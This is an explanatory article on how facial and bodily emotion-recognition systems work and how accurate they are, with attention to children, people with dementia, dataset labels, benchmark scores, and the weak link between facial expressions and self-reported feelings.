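# Emotion recognition from faces and bodies: how accurate it is, and what happens when it misreads distress in children and patients

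## How a system turns a face or a posture into an emotion label

Emotion recognition is the use of software to infer what people feel from outward signs such as their face, voice or movements. Its most common form, facial expression recognition, assigns an emotion label or score to a face in an image or video. Market researchers use it on people watching advertisements. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, describe its spread to children through learning software and screening for developmental conditions.

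Care of older people is another growing use. A community centre in Hefei, in eastern China, has a robot that analyses older people's expressions, eyes, small body movements and physiological signals, then produces a report on each person's mental state, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Ambient Intelligence, Human Impact* (2025) describes eight apartments for older people in Yuma, Arizona, where small cameras record movements and expressions through the day and an algorithm scans the footage for worrying changes.

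Many of the people in front of such cameras are vulnerable, which here means that they depend on others because of age, illness or disability and may be unable to correct a wrong reading. Examples are a baby, or a man with advanced dementia who cannot tell the nurse that he is only tired. Their carers most need to catch distress, meaning pain, fear, misery or agitation that someone responsible for the person ought to notice and respond to. This includes the fear of a resident who wakes and no longer recognises her room, but probably not a resident's boredom with the television.

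### From the camera to the word "sad"

Suppose a camera in a care home films a woman in her eighties sitting between activities, and the software logs her as sad. *Predicting neuropsychiatric symptoms of persons with dementia in a day care center* describes a system, built for a dementia day-care centre in Taiwan, that illustrates how software gets from the video to the label.

First the software has to find her face. The Taiwanese team used a program called RetinaFace, which locates faces in a frame and marks five points on each: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, shifts and scales the picture so that those points land in standard positions, and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels. It discards everything outside the square, including the room, her hands and whoever is talking to her.

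These steps affect whether the system can produce a reading and how accurate it is. If the woman's head is bowed, the system may find no usable face and give no reading, which is different from a reading of "calm". For *Can a humanoid social robot stimulate the interactivity of cognitively impaired elderly?*, researchers filmed nursing-home residents with five cameras but could use only the two that pointed straight at the residents' faces. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, found that some models lose accuracy quickly when the face is cropped a little more loosely than in their training pictures.

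The square then passes through a neural network, in this case MobileFaceNet, a compact design originally meant for checking identities on mobile devices. The network applies small filters to the image in successive layers. The early layers respond to edges and shading, and the later ones to larger patterns such as the shape of a mouth. The network then produces a list of numbers called features. Modern networks compute features using filters set during training, rather than the handwritten rules older systems used.

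The final layer turns features into label scores. For each label *k* it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives a raw score $z_k$. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the raw scores into shares:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, made-up scores for the four moods that the Taiwanese system reported could be 2.0 for sadness, 1.7 for neutral, 0.9 for anger and −1.0 for happiness. These scores convert to shares of 47, 35, 16 and 2 per cent, so the software logs "sad".

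The shares always add up to 100 per cent, so one label gets the largest share even when the face fits none of them. The 47 per cent is at best the chance that whoever labelled the training pictures would have chosen "sad" for a face like the woman's, not the chance that she is sad, because the system is trained to match those human labels. The weights start out random, and the training program repeatedly compares the output for each picture with its label and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The Taiwanese team did this with more than 100,000 face images that it had collected and labelled itself, but it tested the resulting classifier on studio portraits of actors' expressions, not on its own clients.

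Later processing of the label can lose even more information. The team coded anger as 1, sadness as 2, neutral as 3 and happiness as 4, then computed counts, averages and mood swings over seven days to predict each client's score on a standard inventory of dementia symptoms. These calculations no longer include the 47 per cent, and one angry and one neutral reading have the same average as two sad ones.

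Commercial products vary in how they analyse the face. FaceReader, a package psychologists often use, runs two analyses side by side, one based on 500 key points on the face and one on a deep neural network, and merges their results (Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss, 2019, *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*). Posture analysis follows much the same sequence. The software locates the body, typically marks joints such as shoulders, elbows and hips, and classifies their positions or their movement over time. The Glass Room's *Kepler Vision Technologies* describes one such product, which monitors the mood and posture of people in nursing homes and hospitals from their body language on video.

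### Action units

An older method describes the movements of a face before assigning any emotion to them. In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which breaks expressions down into 44 visible movements called action units. For example, AU4 lowers the brow, AU6 raises the cheeks, AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and AU26 drops the jaw. Trained coders score each one from 0 (absent) to 5 (maximum). For the woman in the care home, a coder might record only AU4, at 2, which means her brow is somewhat lowered but doesn't explain why.

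The second step is to translate movements into emotions using a set of rules. One such set treats AU6 together with AU12 as a sign of happiness. EmotioNet, a large image collection, classes a face with AUs 1, 2, 12 and 25 as "happily surprised". Researchers have also combined a few action units into an index of pain. *RAF-AU Database* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) separately labels the movements in real-world photographs and the emotion that onlookers perceive. The distinction matters because people can agree completely that a brow is lowered and still disagree about whether the person is angry, in pain or squinting.

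FACS coding is careful work and very slow. Skiendziel and colleagues report that coding one minute of video can take up to two hours, after about 100 hours of training for the coder. The time required was a large part of the case for automation when Ekman and a group of computer scientists reported to the US National Science Foundation in 1992. Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, points to another reason why the psychology and the technology fitted together so well. In a well-known 1969 study, Ekman and his colleagues showed people photographs of posed faces and asked them to pick one of six emotion words for each. Matching a picture to a word from a short list is also the form of problem that machine learning handles best. Most current systems skip action units and go directly from pixels to the word.

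### Two kinds of output

The label usually comes from a fixed list: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, plus neutral and sometimes contempt. The list doesn't include tiredness, boredom, confusion or pain, and the lack of a pain category is a serious gap for a care home.

The alternative is to place the face on two continuous scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. A person dozing contentedly has positive valence and low arousal, a resident shouting in fear has negative valence and high arousal, and someone withdrawn and miserable has negative valence and low arousal. The scales can register gradual changes that a switch between category labels would miss, and some models output both scales and categories. Scores are not always comparable between products. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) uses an arousal scale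 from −1 to 1, with zero in the middle. FaceReader's arousal scale runs from 0 to 1, with zero at the bottom, according to *The Effectiveness of Facial Expression Recognition in Detecting Emotional Responses*, which applied the software to older people with dementia.

### Whose faces, and whose labels

Two collections of photographs, AffectNet and RAF-DB, supply the training data for many of these systems. Both contain faces from the internet, labeled by people who did not know the people pictured.

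To build AffectNet, Mollahosseini and colleagues searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for 1,250 phrases in six languages, such as "joyful girl" and "astonished senior". They collected over a million images with faces, and twelve annotators at the University of Denver labelled about 450,000 of them by category, adding valence and arousal where they could. Only 4 per cent of the results for fear phrases were labelled "fear", while 29 per cent were labelled "happy". The team thinks this is because people prefer to publish cheerful pictures of themselves. The finished set has about eighteen happy faces for every fearful one.

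One annotator labelled each image, and a second labelled 36,000 of them as a check. The two agreed on the category for 60.7 per cent of these. Agreement was high for happy faces and much lower for neutral ones. When one annotator chose "neutral", the other did so only about half the time, and chose "sad" in 9 per cent of cases. The labels are least reliable for pictures like that of a person sitting in an armchair with a resting face. The annotators could also answer "none" for faces that looked sleepy, bored or confused, and did so for some 35,000 images. Developers usually train on the seven- and eight-category versions, which leave that answer out.

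RAF-DB is much smaller but has many more annotators per picture. In *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, Li, Deng and Du (2017) collected 29,672 images from Flickr using keywords such as "smile", "cry" and "terrified". They gave 315 students and university staff an hour's tutorial and had about 40 of them label each face with one of seven categories. A statistical procedure then estimated each annotator's reliability and weighted the votes accordingly. Forty votes give a more stable label than one and show which faces people disagree about. The labels in both collections still record perceived emotion, which is what observers judge a person to be feeling, and nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt.

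Most of those people are young adults. Microsoft's face-analysis software estimated an average age of 33 across 50,000 AffectNet images, with 57 per cent of faces between 20 and 39 and about 14 per cent at 50 or over. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) reports that under-16s and over-54s make up less than 5 per cent of every dataset it examined, including AffectNet and RAF-DB. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and AffectNet has no recorded ages to check them against. Its successor, *AffectNet+* (2024), gives an age for each image, but a model estimated those ages from the faces too. For RAF-DB, people judged the ages by eye. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) reports that, of the 651 neutral faces in the test images, 458 belong to people aged 20 to 39 and 22 to people aged 70 or over. Whatever the exact proportions, a woman in her eighties is an unusual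 case for a system trained on these pictures.

The pictures also differ in how the expression came about. A posed expression is one that a person makes on request. In the study by Skiendziel and colleagues, 80 young adults practised with a mirror until they could match reference photographs, and repeated any expression that fell short. A spontaneous expression is a reaction to events, such as a patient's wince when a nurse moves a sore hip. Mollahosseini and colleagues note that the two can differ in configuration, intensity and timing. Web photographs fall between the two, since a person grinning for a friend's camera is partly posing but not following a laboratory's instructions. *Technical Challenges for Smooth Interaction With Seniors With Dementia* found in 2021 that few reliable techniques existed for the spontaneous expressions of people with dementia, which are the ones that matter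 in a care home.

### Models that answer in words

A newer type of system, the vision-language model, is a general AI model that takes images or video and answers in words. It needs no special training on emotion. A carer could give it an uncropped image and ask how the woman in the armchair seems, and it might answer that she looks withdrawn and hasn't touched her tea.

*Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models work. An encoder converts the picture into numbers, and another component puts those numbers into the same form as the words of the written question. The model then produces its reply one word or fragment at a time, choosing the most likely continuation given the picture, the question and the reply so far. Because it has no final layer with seven labels, it can give answers such as "tired" or "in pain".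 It can also give reasons, but these are generated in the same way as the rest of the reply and may mention things that are not in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues report that, without further training, these models often do worse on emotion tasks than on other image tasks. Many research groups therefore train them on emotional material. In several of the largest datasets for this purpose, another AI model wrote most of the labels and people only assisted, so the labels are one step further removed from what the person in the picture felt.

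### From a reading to an alert

A carer with many residents cannot use a stream of percentages, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the system raises an alert. Two figures describe how well the alerts work. Sensitivity is the share of people in distress whom the system flags. If 20 residents are in distress and it flags 15 of them, sensitivity is 75 per cent. Specificity is the share of people not in distress whom it does not flag. If 80 other residents are fine and it does not flag 72 of them, specificity is 90 per cent. Lowering the threshold usually means the system flags more of the 20, but also more of the 80. Calculating either figure requires knowing which residents really were in distress, and a stranger's label on a photograph cannot establish that.

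## What an accuracy figure measures: agreement with onlookers or with the person

An accuracy figure is the share of faces in a test set for which the software's output matches a reference answer. A claim of 90 per cent accuracy therefore means little without knowing where the reference answers came from. In most published tests they are observer labels, which are words picked by someone who looked at the picture but had never met the person.

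A frightened five-year-old boy waiting for an injection smiles at the nurse. His felt emotion is fear, but anyone who sees only a photograph of him will probably perceive happiness. The smile raises his lip corners (AU12) and perhaps his cheeks (AU6), and a FACS coder can score these movements perfectly without learning that he is afraid. Software trained on observer labels will most likely output "happy", and the test will count that as correct because the annotators also chose "happy". If the software output "afraid", the test would count an error, and further training on such labels would make it less likely to give the true answer.

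Researchers in the field know that recognising an expression is different from knowing what someone feels. Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, remark that a smile does not mean the person is happy. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines facial expression recognition as identifying observable expressions and the emotional qualities associated with them. It reserves the phrase "experienced affective state" for systems that work from physiological signals such as heart and brain activity. Problems arise when someone treats a score for recognising expressions as evidence about feelings.

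### Scores on photographs

Wang's paper on older faces lists the scores that developers published for three recent open models. On RAF-DB, a set of internet photographs with seven possible labels, QCS scored 92.5 per cent, POSTER++ 92.21 and NLA 89.93. On the seven-class version of AffectNet, the models scored 67.94, 67.49 and 67.06 per cent, respectively.

Much of the roughly 25-point difference probably comes from the labels, since RAF-DB pools about forty votes per face and AffectNet mostly relies on one. No model can come near 100 per cent against labels that a second annotator matched only about 61 per cent of the time, and a model that scores 67 per cent may already match the first annotator about as often as another person would. The annotators had more categories than the models do, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. The 92 per cent on RAF-DB is good evidence that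 software can predict the majority verdict of onlookers, at least for pictures like the ones it trained on.

Small choices in the test also affect the accuracy figure. Hallmen and colleagues tested five open models with the same procedure on AffectNet's raw eight-class validation set of 4,000 images, where random guessing would have an accuracy of about 0.125. EmotiEffLib scored highest at 0.675, followed by DDAMFN++ (0.643), EmoNet (0.594), OpenFace 3.0 (0.562) and LibreFace (0.436). The faces were mostly adult, and the same models do much worse on spontaneous video of children.

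EmoNet's place in that list may seem low, because papers often quote a figure of 0.75 for it. Hallmen and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the original test's use of a cleaned subset and flip augmentation. The subset had 2,733 images and left out almost a third of the set. In flip augmentation, the software analyses each image together with its mirror image and combines the results. The same model scores 0.594 on the raw set with a single pass over each image. The 0.75 is a valid result for cleaned images, but nobody cleans the images from a ward camera before the software analyses them.

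### Commercial systems on posed and spontaneous faces

Dupré and colleagues had eight commercial systems and 14 people label the same 937 short videos. In about half, adults portrayed the six basic emotions on instruction. The rest showed students reacting to scenes from films and television. The human observers matched the reference label for 72 per cent of the videos, and the systems for 48 to 62 per cent. The best two systems came close to the human observers on posed faces, but most systems did worse on spontaneous ones. The top scorer, Facet, was already no longer sold because Apple had bought its maker.

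The people who built the database assigned the reference labels for the spontaneous videos by their own judgement. The human score on that half therefore measures how often 14 onlookers agreed with those earlier judgements, not how often they correctly identified what the students felt. Of the 470 spontaneous videos, 196 were labelled happiness, 13 fear and 3 anger, so a program that output "happiness" every time would have scored 42 per cent. Thirteen videos labelled fear are too few to establish how well any product detects fear.

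Earlier tests described by Dupré and colleagues show that accuracy scores can depend heavily on the test material. Facet scored 97 per cent on standard posed photographs but 63 per cent on moving faces that imitated real-life expressions. Its forerunner, CERT, recognised 89 per cent of intense expressions but only 21 per cent of subtle ones, while people's accuracy fell only from 88 to 79 per cent. CERT's much larger drop ought to worry a care home more than any of the averages, since a resident may show no more than a slight frown. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* found recognition rates from 34 to 83 per cent depending on the database, and posed faces were again easier to recognise. It also found that the software and the human observers tended to confuse the same emotions, as one would expect of software trained on human judgements.

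High accuracy figures are cited more widely than low ones. *Overconfident, but angry at least*, a 2025 paper on facial expressions and bias in self-assessment, justifies its use of FaceReader by citing 88 per cent accuracy on two picture sets and 96 per cent reported by the developer. Dupré and colleagues had measured 57 per cent for an earlier version on a mixture of videos. The software may well have improved since then, but the difference between selected pictures and partly spontaneous video probably explains some of the gap too.

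### Vision-language models

Researchers score general models that answer in words in much the same way. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) tested 16 of them on questions about video clips. One part has yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about the emotion a person in the clip expresses, and random guessing would score 40.13 per cent. Qwen3.5-VL did best with 62.41 per cent, a little over a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. GPT-5.4 scored 61.69 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57.82. The models did better on single clips, where GPT-5.4 reached 70.44 per cent, than on comparisons between two clips, where no model passed 55. When the models had to name the emotions in their own words, the best score was 53.31, on a scale that gives partial credit for answers close to the reference.

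The reference answers here are again observer labels. Fifteen volunteers labelled a core set of clips, and the team kept those on which they largely agreed. For the rest, AI models drafted the emotion words and people verified them. One of those models, GPT-5.4, then scored highest at naming emotions in its own words, and helping to draft the labels may have given it an advantage. The clips also come largely from films and television series, so a model that answers "grief" has recognised the grief an actor portrays, which the actor may not feel.

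Scores fall when the picture is poor. *Face Is Not All You Need* (November 2026) tested seven models on material in which the face or another channel was degraded. The best model, gemini-3.1-flash, reached an F1 score of 46.61 out of 100. (F1 falls when a model misses an emotion or reports one wrongly.) When facial detail was degraded, removing the sound as well cut that model's score from 49.82 to 37.31, so a good part of its performance had come from the voice. Stronger general models have come out since these tests, so the scores will soon be out of date. The source of the labels is a more lasting limit, because a better model's higher score on the same kind of test will still measure agreement with onlookers.

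### Scoring the software against the speaker's own report

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observer labels and tested them against the speakers' self-reports. They used speech and transcripts, without faces, so the results apply to camera-based systems only by analogy, but few studies make this comparison.

El-Tawil and colleagues trained three models on MSP-Podcast, 237 hours of podcast speech that listeners had rated for valence and arousal. WavLM worked from the sound, while Longformer and ModernBERT worked from the words. They tested the models on two collections in which speakers had also rated themselves. In MuSE, people talked for about two minutes without acting and rated themselves straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, speakers acted out conversations and rated themselves later, after watching the recordings.

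The measure of success was the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. An ordinary correlation only checks whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The CCC also penalises a model whose ratings are too high, too low, too bunched or too spread out:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

*x* stands for the model's ratings and *y* for the reference ratings, ρ is the ordinary correlation between them, and σ and μ are the spread and average of each set. A CCC of 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no agreement. Suppose a woman rates her valence on three occasions as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.37 because the model's ratings are 0.3 too high each time.

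The first column of figures in the table compares the human onlookers with the speakers and involves no software. Each cell in the other columns shows the best result from the three models when trained only on the podcast labels.

| Collection and scale | Onlookers and speaker | Model and onlookers | Model and speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | −0.18 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
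| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The paper's main figures, a CCC near 0 for arousal and about 0.3 for valence, are for the MuSE dataset. WavLM, for instance, had a respectable 0.48 for arousal when scored against onlookers' ratings, but 0.03 against the speakers' own. The onlookers' arousal ratings had no positive agreement with the speakers' either, so a model that copied the onlookers perfectly would also have failed. After El-Tawil and colleagues trained the models further on the IEMOCAP self-reports, the best results on MuSE rose only to 0.13 for arousal and 0.34 for valence.

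The results look much better on IEMOCAP, probably because of when the ratings were made, El-Tawil and colleagues think. People who rate themselves from a recording see and hear what an onlooker does, and may partly be judging their own performance. The IEMOCAP speakers were also acting. MuSE is closer to the situation of a patient or a resident, whose feelings matter at the time they have them.

El-Tawil and colleagues had one encouraging result: a language model, gpt-oss-20B, predicted valence better when it estimated that the content of a sample mattered more to the speaker. On samples it rated 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, its predictions reached a CCC of 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. At level 4 they reached 0.49 and 0.65, and at levels 1 and 2 they were near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP. The abstract summarises the high-significance results as roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

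That finding needs some caution, because the same model sorted the samples and made the best predictions, and the researchers reviewed only a tenth of its ratings by hand. It is still plausible, because people often put their feelings into words when they talk about something that matters to them, and in this analysis the models that worked from words consistently did better than the one that worked from sound. A system doesn't have such words to work from when it assesses a baby or a man with advanced dementia.

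### Faces compared with self-report

For faces, figures for agreement with observers are easy to find. In tests by Hallmen and colleagues, EmoNet reached a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.684 for valence and 0.628 for arousal against AffectNet's observer labels. Agreement with the people pictured cannot be measured on AffectNet, because it has no self-reports. Video that allows both comparisons is also scarce. For *DYNEMO*, Tcherkassof et al. (2013) recorded 358 adults during tasks meant to stir emotion and collected their self-reports. Observers continuously rated 125 of the recordings, so software can be scored against both measures on those.

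*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the speech study. The researchers filmed 148 healthy Korean adults watching clips alone that were chosen to cause joy, anxiety or sadness. The commercial software iMotions scored their facial expressions, and the viewers rated how strongly they had felt each emotion. The rank correlation between the two, which measures how consistently people who reported more of an emotion also showed more of it, was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.14 for sadness. The correlation for sadness was too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of that size.

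The viewers reported feeling sad, with a median rating of 7.3 out of 9. Yet their median score for negative expression was almost the same during the sad clips as during neutral ones, 0.18 against 0.17 on the study's logarithmic scale. The software, iMotions, agreed well with a human rater who scored a sample of still frames. Agreement was 0.94 for joy and in the 0.70s for the other expressions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team had already excluded seven people with implausibly high readings, and had found cases where make-up, eyebrow shape or naturally large eyes produced false readings of sadness or fear.

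A 2023 experiment on mood, *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, found no correlation between FaceReader's valence scores and the valence that participants reported. Earlier studies had found that FaceReader's scores changed with induced mood, but they compared the same person in different moods, whereas this one compared different people. If that explains the discrepancy, such software is better suited to detecting a change in one resident's face since yesterday than to ranking residents by how unhappy they are.

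Vision-language models can process the whole scene, which should help them recognize emotion. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe in a sentence or two the emotions of people working with a robot. They compared its descriptions with human ones by converting the text into lists of numbers and computing a similarity score, with a maximum of 1. The model averaged 0.860 against onlookers' descriptions in a craft task, and 0.693 against participants' own words in a different task, where the robot delivered parts for bags of sweets and sometimes deliberately stopped too far away.

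Some of that drop may come from the change of task. Low scores are hard to get on this scale, so 0.693 does not mean that the model was 69 per cent right. In the craft task, an older system that produced strings such as "neutral person, scissors, chair" still scored 0.771 against the onlookers. When Hong and colleagues made Gemini choose one of seven emotion words, it was not significantly closer to the onlookers than the older system was. Its advantage came from descriptions such as "focused", which the usual list of emotions leaves out.

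### The objection that self-report is fallible

People don't always report their own feelings accurately, so a mismatch with a self-report may come from an error in the report. Hong and colleagues note that their participants answered after the robot had finished its delivery, when they could have forgotten or rationalised their first reaction. In the study by Choi and colleagues, viewers rated the clips from screenshots at the end of each half of the session. *Saliency-guided Emotion Modeling* (2025) found discrepancies between viewers' faces and their reports, and suggested that physiological responses may be more reliable than either. It says that earlier mood and poor recall may distort the reports, but that people may also mask their expressions.

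The objection has some force, and a textbook formula gives an idea of how much. Random error in either measurement shrinks the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

*R* is the reliability of each measurement, where 1 means no random error. Suppose, for illustration, that the self-reports in the Korean study had a reliability of 0.7 and the face scores 0.8. The correlation would then rise from 0.43 to 0.57 for joy and from 0.28 to 0.37 for anxiety. For sadness it would rise from 0.14 to 0.19, which is still very weak. Noisy self-reports could therefore mask a fair part of the link for joy, but they would have to be far noisier to mask a strong link for sadness.

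The formula does not cover errors that aren't random. With his father watching, the boy with the needle may say that he isn't scared, and then his smile and his report agree but are both misleading. Closer agreement also doesn't always mean a better report. In the speech study, the self-ratings that best matched the onlookers' were the ones people made from recordings, so a tester could raise a system's apparent accuracy by asking people later and showing them the video.

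None of this makes observer labels a better measure of feeling. Onlookers disagree with one another, and they cannot see fear that does not show. Physiological signals do not solve the problem either, because someone first has to establish that a given pattern of heartbeats goes with fear. According to Wu and colleagues, datasets for this usually label emotions using participants' reports or the event meant to cause the emotion. A sounder approach is to ask people who can answer what they feel, as close to the moment as possible, and to compare their answers with evidence that does not depend on the face, such as what has just happened to them and what they do next.

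The choice of reference also changes who counts as distressed in calculations of sensitivity and specificity. If onlookers' labels define distress, a resident whose misery no onlooker noticed counts as not distressed. Missing her then doesn't reduce a system's sensitivity, while correctly flagging her counts as a false alarm and lowers its specificity.

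## Whether a facial movement shows what someone feels

Software that labels a lowered brow "angry" infers a feeling from a movement, and so does a nurse who reads the same face. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call this a reverse inference because it goes from a visible effect back to its supposed cause. Their review has some authority because the five scientists who wrote it came from different theoretical camps. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, the association asked them to do the work, and they spent two years on more than 1,000 studies, unsure at the start whether they would agree.

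"Angry people scowl" can be true while "people who scowl are angry" is false. Most people with flu cough, but most people coughing on a train don't have flu, because colds, smoking and dust make people cough too. A man may likewise scowl because he is angry, or because he is reading small print, has stomach ache or wants a stranger to leave him alone. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given that":

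$$p(\text{scowl} \mid \text{angry}) \neq p(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl})$$

How often angry people scowl is different from how often a scowl indicates anger. To infer anger from a scowl, software needs the second figure, which also depends on how often people scowl for other reasons and on how common anger is. *What's Not Written on Your Face*, a news item about the review, confused the two. It reported that "a scowl indicates anger only 30 percent of the time", when the finding was that angry people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time. The review could not have supplied the second figure, since most studies don't report how often people scowl when they are not angry.

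A scowl is good evidence of anger only if four conditions hold. Angry people must usually scowl, which Barrett and colleagues call reliability, and people who are not angry must rarely scowl (specificity). Both must be true across different people and settings, not only for students in a laboratory (generalizability). Researchers must also have confirmed that the people they counted as angry were angry, using evidence that doesn't come from the face or from anyone's opinion of it (validity). Reliability here is close to the sensitivity of an alert, and differs from the *R* in the correction formula, which stood for freedom from random error.

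Developers have sometimes taken all four for granted. Microsoft, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, described the eight emotion categories its Emotion API used to label faces as "understood to be cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

Detecting a facial movement is easier than inferring an emotion from it. Automated coding of action units agreed with expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed pictures. In a 2017 contest between 38 systems on everyday images, accuracy was below 83 per cent. Such systems have probably improved since, but even one that detected lowered brows perfectly would still need the four premises to hold before it could report anger.

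### How often people make the expected face

In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to stir an emotion, such as a film clip, ask them what they feel and code how their faces move. Barrett and colleagues drew on a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 76 such experiments, covering 4,487 people. On average, the expected face appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion averaged .31 and ranged from .06 to .45. In Northeastern Global News' *‘Emotion detection’ AI is a $20 billion industry*, Barrett said that people make the expected expression about 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

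In their review, Barrett and colleagues treat rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong support for the premise, 40 to 69 as moderate and 20 to 39 as weak, so 22 per cent is near the bottom of the scale. They adapted these cut-offs from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. Keltner is a prominent defender of the idea that emotions have typical faces, so it is hard to dismiss the standard as one invented by opponents. A defender could still object to its use here, because it was first used for studies in which people name the emotion in a photograph, not for studies of what people's own faces do.

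Durán and Fernández-Dols followed their pooled figures with a fuller analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), which reports three meta-analyses on happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The strictest included only studies that had used the Facial Action Coding System to look for the full expression, and found an average co-occurrence of .13. If that figure is a proportion, like the earlier 22 per cent, the full expression appeared in about one episode in eight. The second also accepted partial expressions and other coding methods, and found an average of .23. The third correlated the intensity of the emotion people reported with the intensity of the predicted expression, and found a correlation of .30.

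The rise from .13 to .23 suggests that people often make only part of the expected face, such as raising their brows without opening their mouth, though some of the rise may come from the other coding methods. The link between emotion and face was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also differed between samples, which Durán and Fernández-Dols take as a sign that facial expressions need a more complex explanation. They conclude that the six emotions do not reliably appear with their predicted faces.

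### The case for reading the same figures as strong

Witkower, Rule and Tracy, in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same analysis. They point out that the association, a correlation of .30, is 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, which puts that average at about .2. They add that it is larger than 76 per cent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses across personality and social psychology. By this standard, the correlation is a success and gives some support to a theory that predicted it.

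Witkower and colleagues also object to which studies Durán and Fernández-Dols counted. The analysis left out designs that follow the same person through different emotions, and its main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement. The first omission could matter a good deal. Some people's faces hardly move and others grimace at everything, so a comparison between people mixes differences in feeling with differences in expressiveness. Comparing each person with themselves removes the differences in expressiveness. FaceReader's results with induced moods fit this, since its scores followed mood within a person but not between people. Amusement is the pleasant state most likely to make people smile visibly, and whether it belongs under happiness depends on what one thinks happiness is. Witkower and colleagues expect that a more inclusive analysis would give even larger effects.

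Both sides use the word "reliably", but they don't mean the same thing by it. For Witkower and colleagues it means that the association is real and substantial, and the evidence supports them. Anyone who wants to diagnose a single person needs it to mean that the face can be trusted in that one case. A short calculation shows how far apart these are. Take two people who have watched the same film, and guess that the one with the stronger expression feels the stronger emotion. If both measures follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the chance of guessing correctly is:

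$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

With no correlation, the guess is right half the time. With a correlation of .30, it is right about 60 per cent of the time, and being right 90 per cent of the time would require a correlation of .95. Correcting for noise with the reliabilities assumed earlier for the Korean study would raise the .30 to .40, but the guess would still be right only 63 per cent of the time.

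A correlation of .30 is useful for averaging over large groups. With a hundred viewers, a researcher can be fairly sure that the correlation isn't a fluke, and with a thousand, an advertiser may learn which of two advertisements is funnier. It is less useful to the nurse in the care home, who is judging one woman and can't average out the differences between people.

The online essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* explains why neither camp seems to lose. The correlation between expressions and emotions is above zero but short of perfect, which refutes both the claim that expressions are arbitrary social conventions and the claim that each emotion has one fixed face. Each camp can therefore claim to have won by refuting a position that hardly anyone holds. Barrett objected that the essay overstates the view she attacks, and that she rejects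 weaker versions of it too. The practical argument is about one of those weaker versions, namely that faces are regular enough to diagnose from.

### What professional actors do

A film clip in a laboratory seldom provokes much rage, so mild feelings might explain some of the weak results. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) used more dramatic material. They studied 604 photographs of well-briefed actors playing detailed scenes, taken from two books by Howard Schatz. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

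The team had 839 people read the scenes without the pictures and rate how far each evoked 13 emotions, including anger, fear, pride and shame. Each scene went into the category with the highest rating. Three experts then coded the actors' faces by hand, because the team's certified coders had found that software systematically miscoded certain action units. To compare a face with the expected one, Le Mau and colleagues computed a match score:

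$$m = \frac{2 \times \text{action units in both faces}}{\text{total action units in the two faces}}$$

One proposed anger face, for example, has a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips (AUs 4, 5, 7 and 23). An actor who lowers his brow, tightens his eyelids and parts his lips (AUs 4, 7 and 25) shares two of those movements, so his score is 0.57 (4/7). A score of 1 means the two faces have the same movements.

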